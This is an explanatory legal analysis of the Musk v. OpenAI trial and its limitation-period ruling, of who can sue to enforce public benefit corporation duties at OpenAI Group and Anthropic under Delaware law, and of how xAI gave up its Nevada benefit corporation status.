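The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk was the first witness. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity" and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers responded that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. This was a better response to the accusation that the charity had lost money than to the accusation that it had abandoned its purpose.

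The most damaging documents for OpenAI came from Brockman's private journal. In 2017, while he and Altman were assuring Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they became a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. The journal is good evidence that Brockman doubted what they were telling Musk. But OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, about sixteen months later, and the entries aren't evidence of what everyone intended during that time.

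Altman and Brockman gave the jury a different history, testifying that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, tried to fold it into his car company, Tesla, and stopped funding it when the others refused. They said he then started a competitor and sued once OpenAI had succeeded. The court record supports parts of this account. In one email, for example, Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described the lawsuit as part of a "relentless" campaign that also included press attacks and a "sham bid" for its assets.

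Musk's motives are separate from his legal rights, because a competitor can also be a donor whom a charity misled. His motives could have mattered under another defence, "unclean hands", which allows a court to refuse help to someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI raised this defence, citing Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a rival AI business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the jury did not decide that question either.

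Musk's claims were about what the founders had promised him as a donor and what happened to his gifts, so even a victory might have established very little about whether OpenAI develops AI safely. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about a for-profit AI company while building one.

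### When did the clock start?

A limitation period normally starts when every element of a claim exists. California delays the start if the plaintiff doesn't know about the wrong, but only until he has reason to discover it. So Musk could not wait until he had proof. If he learned enough before August 2021 to make a reasonable person investigate, his trust claim was too late.

The jury saw evidence of a long series of warnings. Most of the events below appear in the judge's January 2026 ruling, and all but the last two happened before the cut-off date for the trust claim.

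| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| September 2017 | Musk writes that he may be "a fool" who is funding a startup for free. He later testified that he began to suspect a swindle that year. |
| February 2018 | He leaves the board but keeps paying OpenAI's rent. |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit arm. He doesn't reply. |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement of the new company. Musk asks him to make clear that he has no financial interest in it. |
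| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment. |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment. He writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft". |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion. |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit. |

Musk's public comment of September 2020 looks like the hardest piece of evidence for him to explain. Responding to reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, he called this "the opposite of open". He wrote this almost eleven months before the cut-off date, and it concerned the two things he later sued over, closed technology and control by commercial interests.

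Dropping the first lawsuit probably made no difference, because the evidence dates from so early. If Musk had kept the February 2024 state case alive, the three-year cut-off would have moved back about five months, to February 2021, but he made his comment about Microsoft before that date.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him the important facts. When Altman described the new company in March 2019, he wrote that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit. OpenAI's representative testified that investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got what was left. Musk said that he understood the breach only after Microsoft's $10 billion deal. Under that deal, the limit on Microsoft's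 return started at $60 billion and would grow by 20% a year from 2025. Musk called the cap an illusion, which is understandable because at that rate the limit doubles about every four years.

This was a serious argument. A donor can hear that a charity has set up a small, limited subsidiary without learning that the charity has been emptied. Even the groups that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 accepted that the 2019 transfer was technically lawful. If they were right, Musk may have had nothing to sue over until later.

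But the closer Musk moved the breach to 2023, the harder it became to connect it to money he had given by 2020 and to promises made in 2017. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that the charity had spent his donations years before the limitation period ended. He would have needed to show that the trust also covered the technology his money had helped to create.

### Why did the judge adopt the jury's finding?

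The nine jurors were an advisory jury. In federal court, the right to a jury mostly covers the kinds of claims that England's common-law courts once heard, such as claims for damages. Claims for breach of trust went to the courts of equity, where judges decided without juries. A federal judge can still ask a jury for advice on such a claim but must make the final decision.

Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case over timing, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Those refusals are consistent with her final decision, because before trial she had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favour and ask whether a reasonable jury could believe him. After hearing the witnesses, the jury had to decide whether it actually believed him.

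The jurors deliberated for less than two hours. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that they answered only the questions about time limits. They did not have to give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the 2020 comment, the draft terms or something else persuaded them. When the verdict arrived, Wazzan had been testifying before the judge for an hour about how much OpenAI should pay.

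Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding immediately, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims "as untimely", according to Fortune (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too. She told the parties a short written ruling would follow.

The decision therefore leaves open whether Musk's gifts were conditional, whether Altman and Brockman told him the truth, and whether OpenAI was entitled to move its work into a for-profit company. In January, the court had found only that Musk had enough evidence for a trial.

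### Does the result make it easier to loot a charity?

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said it created "a precedent to loot charities". He also attacked Gonzalez Rogers as a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was "substantive", because it meant Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. But the jury found only that Musk had sued too late and did not decide why he had waited.

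The jury's finding about what Musk knew does not bind other courts, and *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* notes that the ruling set no formal precedent. Other donors may find the January ruling, which went in Musk's favor, more useful. They can cite it to argue that California lets donors sue, even if they gave through a donor-advised fund.

His practical worry is that insiders could commercialise a charity in small steps, reassure its donors after each one, and then argue that the limitations period began with the first. Outsiders rarely see the documents that would expose this. Brockman's journal, for example, became public because Musk sued. But the discovery rule protects donors when a charity has really hidden something from them, because the period doesn't start until they have reason to look. OpenAI, however, sent Musk its draft terms and announced the new company publicly.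 The result is therefore more helpful to a charity that changes course openly while its donors do nothing than to one that changes course in secret.

There are also good reasons to make donors sue quickly. Memories fade, and other people make decisions on the assumption that an arrangement is lawful. Microsoft, for example, had invested about $13 billion by the time of the lawsuit. Without a deadline, a donor could wait to see whether the business succeeded and sue only if it became valuable. This concern was real in Musk's case because he had founded xAI in March 2023, about seventeen months before he filed the federal case.

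The time bar seems fair to Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI, received its plans in advance and could afford any lawyer he wanted. It would be much harsher on someone who had given $500. The 2019 announcement was public, so a court might decide that it put every donor on notice, including those who did not know what a capped-profit company was.

The state can in principle fill this gap, since it has until 2029 to sue over the 2019 transfer. But Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, and his November 2026 lawsuit does not rely on charity law. He seems unlikely to reopen the transfer, and a successor would have to explain why the state had waited. The verdict leaves the most important transfer in OpenAI's history without a court ruling on whether it was lawful, though Musk was wrong that it gives charities a licence to steal.

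### What is left of the case?

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that he has filed a notice of appeal or that the court has ruled. A party can usually appeal only after the trial court has decided the whole case. The judge divided this case into phases, so Musk may have to wait until the second phase ends unless she enters a separate final judgment on the first.

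The appeal would be difficult because the question of timing was factual, as Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict, according to DW. Appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could identify a legal error, for instance in how the judge explained to the jury when the time limit for suing starts to run. OpenAI could also defend its victory on other grounds, including that a donor like Musk had no standing, so an appeal would put at risk the ruling most useful to other donors.

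The second phase includes claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke federal and California antitrust laws, and claims of unfair competition and false advertising. It also includes OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interfering with its business prospects. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers predicted that the full case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. No decision on these claims appears to have been reported since the verdict. If the counterclaims go to trial, a court may have to decide whether Musk's $97.4 billion bid was a sham, but that would not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises to its donors.

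## Who can enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation?

Musk sued OpenAI as a donor to a charity. A public benefit corporation has stockholders instead of donors, and in Delaware only stockholders who hold a minimum stake can sue over its balancing duty. That minimum is worth about $17 billion at OpenAI Group, whose shares don't trade on an exchange, and $2 million at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026.

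### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware created the public benefit corporation on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. The rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*.

Under section 362, the company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good cause qualifies, because the definition covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit could be clean water for one town or, as in Anthropic's charter, the long-term benefit of humanity.

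Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the named benefit. Under section 365(b), however, directors do not owe a duty to someone just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's directors should therefore consider a translator who loses work to Claude, but the translator has no claim if they don't.

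The other limit is that directors meet their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff must therefore show that the directors failed to inform themselves, had a personal interest in the outcome, or chose something no sensible person would choose, not just that they struck a poor balance.

Section 365(c) makes it harder to prove a personal interest, because owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict over balancing. This matters at an AI lab, where a director's shares may be worth a great deal. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance properly by a director without a conflict does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of personal liability. Delaware companies can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty,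 so such a director would probably pay nothing. The main remedy a successful plaintiff could hope for is a court order, such as one blocking a decision.

Under section 366, the company must report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must contain:

- the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
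- objective facts about the company's success, based on those standards
- an assessment of that success.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it can make them easy to meet. The company does not have to publish the report or hire an outside auditor unless its charter or bylaws require it to. OpenAI Group's promise to California is stricter because it requires the report to be public and yearly, but the statute is more specific about what the report must contain.

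### 2% of the shares or $2 million

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. On the day they file, the plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

For a listed company worth $100 million, both tests require a $2 million stake. The required stake stays at $2 million for listed companies worth more than $100 million. Unlisted companies have no such ceiling, so the required stake rises with the company's value.

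| Company | Total value | Value of 2% | Stock needed to sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small listed company | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Unlisted company | $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI Group, unlisted | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Anthropic before listing | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Very large listed company | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million (0.0002%) |

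The figure for OpenAI comes from CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and the one for Anthropic from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so 24,097 shares were worth just over $2 million at that price. The listing therefore lowered the threshold by a factof nearly ten thousand but did not change the directors' duties.

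Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation can bring a derivative suit no matter how few shares they own, as Open Casebook notes. In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because the directors won't sue themselves, and any money recovered goes to the company. In a direct suit, stockholders sue over harm to themselves. The older wording of section 367, in the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, so a small stockholder could argue that a direct suit needed no minimum holding. Delaware has since closed this gap by extending the section to "any other type of action" to enforce the balancing duty.

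The minimum ownership requirement does not apply to other complaints. A stockholder with a single share of a benefit corporation could still sue over a contract that secretly enriched a director, or probably over a missing section 366 report.

Suppose Anthropic releases a model on 1 March 2027 after cutting its safety tests short. A nonprofit that has owned 500 Anthropic shares since January wants to sue in June, when the price has fallen to $60. Meeting the $2 million minimum now takes 33,334 shares, so the nonprofit needs to find other stockholders who own at least 32,834 between them. In a derivative suit, Delaware also requires plaintiffs to have owned stock when the decision they are challenging was made, which rules out people who bought shares after 1 March because the release alarmed them.

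The group must then ask Anthropic's board to bring the case itself, or persuade the judge that asking would be pointless. The court would consider the directors' decision only after that, and the group would still have to overcome the protection in section 365(b). The group's best hope would be evidence that the board never learned about the missing tests. If the directors had read a memo on the tests, discussed the risk and released the model anyway, the group would probably lose.

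### What does a stock market listing change?

Once a company's stock is listed, shareholders who care about its mission can sue without the support of a very large investor. A thousand people with $2,000 of stock each could sue together. Many Anthropic employees probably own enough to sue alone, and they are more likely than outsiders to know when the company has ignored a danger.

A listed company also has to disclose more. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that this could be as powerful an incentive as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure, because many more people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust.

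But stockholders who want more profit gain the same right to sue. The stockholders' financial interest is one of the three interests that directors must balance, so a hedge fund with $2 million of stock could claim that Anthropic's directors had given that interest too little weight. In their prospectus letter, Anthropic's founders describe a decision that such a fund could challenge, which was to hold back the company's most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026).

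If a fund sued to make Anthropic release models faster, it would probably lose, because section 365(b) protects careful decisions that favour safety as much as careful decisions that favour profit. But the fund has more reason to sue than a stockholder who wants the company to slow down. The fund's shares may rise if it wins, while the other stockholder would probably lose money on the shares by winning and must also pay lawyers.

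Pension funds and index funds have different incentives because they own a slice of nearly every large company. If a reckless AI release damaged the whole economy, they could lose far more on their other holdings than they gained on Anthropic. This makes them good plaintiffs for the mission in theory, but they seldom sue a company's directors over how it does business, and they would have to justify the cost of the lawsuit to their own savers.

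A listing also lets competitors sue as shareholders. If OpenAI Group goes public, Musk could buy $2 million of its stock and challenge its directors' later decisions. He could not use the shares to bring a derivative suit over the 2019 transfer or the recapitalization, since he would not have owned them at the time.

### Who could sue OpenAI Group?

While OpenAI Group remains private, very few investors can reach 2% alone. The Foundation and Microsoft each held more than a quarter of the company at the recapitalization, so both are still far above 2% even if later fundraising has diluted their stakes. SoftBank probably qualifies too. Employees could pool their stock, but they would need about $17 billion of it to reach 2%.

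Microsoft and SoftBank invested to make money, so they would be unlikely enforcers of the mission. In theory, the Foundation has a motive to enforce it, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be authorising a lawsuit against themselves. If they concluded that the company had neglected its mission, they could use the Class N stock to replace the company's directors without going to court.

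If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares to fund its grants, it would probably no longer own enough of the company to sue over balancing.

Section 367 restricts suits to enforce the statutory balancing duty. It may not cover the rule that OpenAI Group's safety decisions consider only the mission, because that rule is in the company's charter. A former employee with a few shares could argue that releasing a dangerous model for profit had broken the charter, and that a suit over the charter requires no minimum shareholding. OpenAI would presumably reply that the rule only adjusts the balancing duty, so the minimum still applies.

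An investor could also challenge the same rule for conflicting with Delaware's corporation law, which a charter normally cannot contradict. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the other two, but the charter forbids them to consider those interests in safety decisions. OpenAI could answer that balancing allows directors to give some interests no weight in some decisions, or that its investors accepted the rule when they bought shares. The Delaware attorney general evidently saw no fatal conflict, since she made the rule a condition of the deal, but her view would not bind a judge.

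### Who could sue Anthropic?

Before the listing, Anthropic's large corporate backers, such as Amazon and Google, were the most likely to reach 2%. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which it calls Class N and which are unrelated to the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock. Section 367 counts shares whether or not they carry votes.

Ordinary investors have more reason to value the right to sue at Anthropic than at most companies because they have so little voting power. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warns voting shareholders they may have difficulty replacing directors and managers.

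The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, probably can't sue under section 367 on its own. It has one share, which carries no right to profits and which it can't sell. That is far less than 2% of the company, and it is hard to see how the share could have a market value of $2 million. The trustees would have to find other stockholders to join them.

The trustees' main power is over the board, and it is limited. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other stockholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee, according to the Associated Press. Gadinis pointed out that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". Mowshowitz (2026),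 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

These limits make the trust's inability to sue more important. If the three directors it elects were outvoted on releasing a model, the trustees could replace them, but that wouldn't change the majority. If the trust could sue, it could at least bring the decision before a judge.

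As designed in 2023, Anthropic's trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough, to enforce the trust's own terms. Here too, members of the public could not go to court if they thought the trustees were neglecting their job.

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic has promised to put at least 5% of its stock into a fund for public causes, and that its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. A charity that received even $2 million of these shares could sue over later decisions, and could consider more than the share price. These gifts might eventually create the best plaintiffs for enforcing the mission. But a fund whose managers depended on Anthropic would be unlikely to sue it, and a charity might hesitate to sue its largest donor's company.

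### Has anyone tested the balancing duty?

Delaware's judges seem to have said little about how directors must balance the three interests. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on making stockholders wealthier, while directors of a public benefit corporation "must balance stockholder pecuniary interests with the interests of other stakeholders", as quoted by Gadinis.

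This confirms that balancing is required, which helps a board that wants to turn down a profitable opportunity. It does not establish how lopsided a decision must be before a judge would intervene, so Anthropic's directors can't tell from those words whether, for example, spending 1% of the company's computing power on safety research would be too little.

A likely reason for the lack of guidance is that stockholders have little to gain from such a suit and, because of section 365(b), little chance of winning it. A disappointed investor will usually find it easier to allege self-dealing or false statements. The minimum holding is a less likely reason and can't be the only one, because 2% of a private startup worth $20 million is only $400,000, which a founder or an early investor may well own.

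Few benefit corporations are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". An eyewear company can often do good cheaply, for instance by giving away glasses, and its investors may even like the publicity. Delaying a model that would earn billions of dollars is a much harder choice, and more money is available to fund a lawsuit over it.

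### What do companies tell investors?

Listed benefit corporations have warned investors about these suits. The insurer Lemonade, for example, has told its stockholders that the balancing duty may expose it to more derivative litigation. Such warnings usually concern the company's cost of defending the suits, rather than the chance that a court will find it has neglected the public.

Anthropic tells investors on the front of its prospectus that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and must balance their financial interests against other interests. This disclosure also helps Anthropic's directors, because anyone who bought shares after reading it will find it harder to claim surprise when the board gives up revenue for safety.

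The prospectus may be less helpful to someone who wants to sue because Anthropic did too little for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible and downplayed both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. A plaintiff would want specific promises to compare with the board's conduct, and general statements about benefiting humanity don't provide them.

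In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and no public version of the filing seems to have appeared by early December. Before the sale, it will have to publish a prospectus, which should show how it explains to investors that its directors must ignore shareholders' returns in safety decisions.

### Can an attorney general step in?

Sections 361 to 368 give no role to an attorney general. Section 367 even seems to exclude one, because it bars "any action" to enforce the balancing duty by anyone who doesn't own enough stock. If Anthropic's directors abandoned the public benefit in its charter, neither Delaware nor California could sue them for that reason alone.

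Both states keep the powers they have over any business. They can sue Anthropic for deceiving customers or endangering the public, as California has done with OpenAI. Delaware could also ask a court to revoke Anthropic's charter. But the court would be very reluctant to dissolve a company worth about a trillion dollars over a disagreement about priorities, and the company would argue that the state was using revocation to enforce the balancing duty.

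A state could sue under section 367 as a stockholder. Public pension funds in California and elsewhere invest in most large listed companies, so some will probably own far more than $2 million of Anthropic's stock and could sue like any other investor. However, they would have to act for their pensioners, and an attorney general could not simply order them to sue on humanity's behalf.

If OpenAI Group's directors neglected the mission, a state attorney general could sue the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, for failing to intervene. This gives the 2025 deal a substantial advantage over a standalone benefit corporation, even if some of the deal's terms are weak.

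### Is narrow standing a good idea?

An advanced AI company affects almost everyone, and people want different things from it. A patient might want a medical model released immediately, while a security researcher might want it delayed for a year. If both could sue for neglect of the public benefit, judges would have to decide which release date was better for humanity, and directors would face a lawsuit whichever date they chose. Directors might then take the legally safest course, even if another would serve the mission better.

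Anthropic's founders also seem to have preferred safeguards inside the company. They thought AI developers were not yet subject to the external laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also believed that Anthropic had to lead commercially to lead on safety. A company with that plan needs directors who can make risky decisions quickly, and giving many people standing to sue would make this harder.

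Critics such as Not For Private Gain object that only shareholders can act when a benefit corporation disregards its mission. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who "actually gets to say no" when Anthropic's mission and profits conflict. The text of the statute gives that power to the board, then to the people who elect the board, and finally to any stockholder who meets the requirements of section 367.

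The case for narrow standing is a weak defence of section 367 as it applies to a listed AI lab, though it is a reasonable argument against letting everybody sue. The $2 million shareholding threshold does almost nothing to protect directors from a hedge fund, but it prevents a nonprofit with deep knowledge of AI safety and no shares from suing. This makes standing depend on wealth rather than commitment to the mission. Section 365(b) already provides most of the protection for careful directors, and would still do so if a few more people could sue.

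Some investors' advocates would object to any widening of the right to sue. Fried and Reiter, the Harvard critics of mission guardians, think these companies already give investors too little protection. According to Fortune, only three companies have ever let such guardians override investors inside a for-profit business, and one of them, Ben & Jerry's, "ended in spectacular failure". But suing directors is different from overriding investors, because a guardian can impose its own view of the mission, while a plaintiff has to convince a judge that the directors broke the law.

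### How could more people get the right to sue?

A modest change would be to copy the model benefit corporation law that many other states have used. That law also sets a 2% ownership minimum for stockholders who sue, but it lets any director sue and allows a company's charter or bylaws to give other people that right. Anthropic could then have given it to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director elected by the trust could also have sued over a decision after being outvoted, much as the three trustees did in *Holt*, the California case about the osteopathic college.

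An attorney general with the power to sue would be a plaintiff without a financial stake. But in charity enforcement, elected officials often favour local jobs, and their offices are short of staff. Delaware's attorney general would also be supervising companies that pay fees to the state and can move elsewhere. Giving standing to a few named organisations with expertise in AI safety might work better, though a company that could choose them would be tempted to pick friendly ones.

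Companies can strengthen their own duties without new legislation. Section 365(c) lets a charter treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal damages. A lab could also sign a contract with an outside organisation, promising to complete certain tests before each release. The organisation could sue over a missed test without owning shares, because it would be enforcing the contract rather than the balancing duty. But the lab would have to volunteer, and the two sides could later agree to cancel the contract.

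Any new plaintiff would still need evidence. Gadinis argues that Anthropic remains most exposed on monitoring, since companies often suppress their failures and insiders usually learn of them long before outsiders do. Anthropic warns that its monitoring doesn't cover all uses of its models, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. The company is working with outside evaluators to address this. If the evaluators could publish their findings, stockholders and regulators would have stronger evidence to take to court than the board's own account.

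## How did xAI give up its benefit corporation status?

A benefit corporation can drop the duties that come with that status and become an ordinary company. xAI did so in May 2024, during Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused it of breaking an agreement to stay a nonprofit. The change went largely unnoticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

### What do the records show?

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp., the original company, filed for-profit articles of incorporation on 9 March 2023 and had not amended them by 14 April. xAI could still have been a benefit corporation from the start, because benefit corporations are also for-profit companies and the printout doesn't reproduce the articles.

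The status became public that December. The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* cited a filing xAI had made with Nevada in late November. So xAI was a benefit corporation for between five and fourteen months.

Gizmodo quoted the purpose in that filing as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". This wording comes almost word for word from the definition of "general public benefit" in Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), the state's benefit corporation law. Every Nevada benefit corporation must have this purpose. xAI could have added a specific benefit, such as developing AI safely, but the press accounts don't mention one.

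MediaPost cited state records for the May 2024 date. A year after that date, Fortune (2025) still named xAI alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. Neither xAI nor Musk's lawyers seem to have explained the change publicly.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March 2023 | X.AI Corp. files its articles in Nevada | State filing history |
| Late November 2023 | xAI describes itself to Nevada as a benefit corporation | Press reports of the filing |
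| May 2024 | xAI ends the status | Press reports of state records |
| 28 March 2025 | X.AI Corp. becomes a subsidiary of X.AI Holdings Corp., which also acquires X, the social network | SpaceX's prospectus |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires X.AI Holdings Corp. | SpaceX's prospectus |

The timing was awkward for Musk, but his suit against OpenAI was over gifts to a charity, and xAI had never been one. Its investors had put in money to make a profit, so they could not claim that xAI had turned a donation to private use.

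### The vote that Nevada requires

A Nevada benefit corporation gives up that status by amending its articles to delete the statement that it is one. The amendment must pass what the statute calls a "minimum status vote". Every class and series of shares gets to vote, including shares that normally carry no votes, and each must approve by two thirds of all the votes its holders could cast. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Startups usually create a new series for each round of funding, so the investors in any one round may be able to block the amendment.

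The company's articles can raise this threshold but can't lower it. A merger that would end the status needs the same vote, as does a sale of substantially all the company's property outside the ordinary course of business. Otherwise, a company could avoid the vote by moving its business into an ordinary corporation.

Chapter 78B does not require the company to tell its customers, its employees or any attorney general that it is giving up benefit corporation status. Its shareholders must vote on the change, and the company must file the amendment with the state, where anyone can look it up.

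Nevada gives dissenting shareholders more protection when a company becomes a benefit corporation than when it stops being one. If an existing corporation adopts the status, dissenters can make it buy their shares at market value. The chapter gives them no such right when the company drops the status, even if they bought their shares because of its mission.

### Could Musk have done it alone?

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk held a majority of the votes in xAI throughout the period its accounts cover, from 2023 to 2025. A majority was not enough to end xAI's benefit corporation status, so either Musk held two thirds of every class and series of stock or other investors agreed.

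SpaceX's shares show how much the class vote can matter. Before its public offering, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes, enough to act alone under a simple majority rule. But if SpaceX had been a Nevada benefit corporation with only those two classes, he would have needed the holders of about another 54% of Class A to end that status. Holders of slightly more than a third of Class A could have stopped him with less than 4% of the total votes.

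Nevada's rule can restrain even a founder who controls a company, but only if investors vote against the founder. When xAI ended its benefit corporation status, its directors no longer had a statutory duty to consider the community or the environment alongside the shareholders. Most investors had little reason to vote against that change.

A benefit corporation may be able to avoid the class vote by using a holding company. In a share exchange, its shareholders swap their shares for shares in a parent company. If the benefit corporation keeps its status as a subsidiary, the class vote doesn't seem to apply to the exchange. The parent then owns every share and can later approve ending the status by itself. But a judge might treat the two steps as a single plan and require the original shareholders' vote. xAI didn't need to try this, since it had dropped the status about ten months before its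 share exchange with X.

### Could anyone have objected?

Nevada gives slightly more people the right to sue than Delaware does. A claim that a benefit corporation has neglected its purpose or its duties can come from:

- the company itself
- any director
- a shareholder with at least 2% of a single class or series
- an owner of 5% of the company's parent
- anyone else whom the articles or bylaws authorise.

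Users, neighbours and attorneys general are not on the list. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

A director or qualifying shareholder could have argued that the board proposed the exit without considering the factors the statute requires, including the company's ability to achieve its public benefit. This claim would have been hard to win, because the directors had to consider that factor but did not have to give it priority, and Nevada courts presume that directors acted properly. A brief discussion of the public benefit before recommending the exit might well have satisfied the statute.

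A defect in the vote would have been a much better objection. If a single series had fallen short of two thirds, the amendment would have had no effect and xAI would legally have remained a benefit corporation. Nothing public suggests this happened, but outsiders would need the voting records to check.

### Is it easier to leave in Delaware?

Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for a public benefit corporation to give up that status. It removed the rule in 2020, so a company can now drop the status as it would make most other charter amendments. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it. The same reform made it easier for ordinary companies to become benefit corporations, which may have attracted some that would otherwise have stayed away.

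As a result, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are less protected by their state's statute than xAI was by Nevada's, so they depend more on restrictions that they or their regulators have added.

| Company | Shareholder vote needed to leave | Other checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, before May 2024 | Two thirds of every class and series | None known |
| OpenAI Group | Majority of the voting power | The Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California for a change of mission |
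| Anthropic | Majority of the voting power, unless its charter sets a higher bar | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of seven directors; stockholders get a public document |

The OpenAI Foundation's approval right is the main protection against OpenAI Group giving up its benefit status. With only 26% of the shares at the recapitalization, the Foundation could have lost an ordinary vote. The list of steps that need its approval includes a change of mission but doesn't name the loss of benefit status. OpenAI would have a weak argument that becoming an ordinary corporation with the same words in its charter leaves the mission unchanged, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must focus on making stockholders wealthier.

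The Foundation also appoints the directors who would have to propose the amendment. OpenAI Group would find it almost impossible to give up its benefit corporation status if the Foundation wanted to keep it. If the Foundation's board favoured giving it up, California could stop the change only by suing.

Anthropic's trust has less control over a decision to give up benefit corporation status. The other four directors could outvote the three it elects. Those four and the founders could end the status without the trust's agreement if the founders' 50.1% of the votes on general matters counts towards a charter amendment and the charter requires no separate vote by another class. Under the trust's original 2023 design, the company had to notify it of actions that could significantly alter the business, but this right to notice didn't let the trust block them.

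So Anthropic's benefit status is probably about as secure as its founders' commitment to it. They have staked a lot of their reputation on the mission, so they seem unlikely to give up the status early, but their successors may care less. Anthropic could not drop it as quietly as xAI did, because a listed company has to give stockholders a public document about a charter amendment before the change takes effect. That would give journalists, employees and regulators time to react.

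### What did the mergers change?

xAI had already given up its benefit corporation status when it merged with X. The merger put the original company under X.AI Holdings Corp., alongside the social network, which had its own debts, advertisers and users. Musk controlled both businesses before and after the merger.

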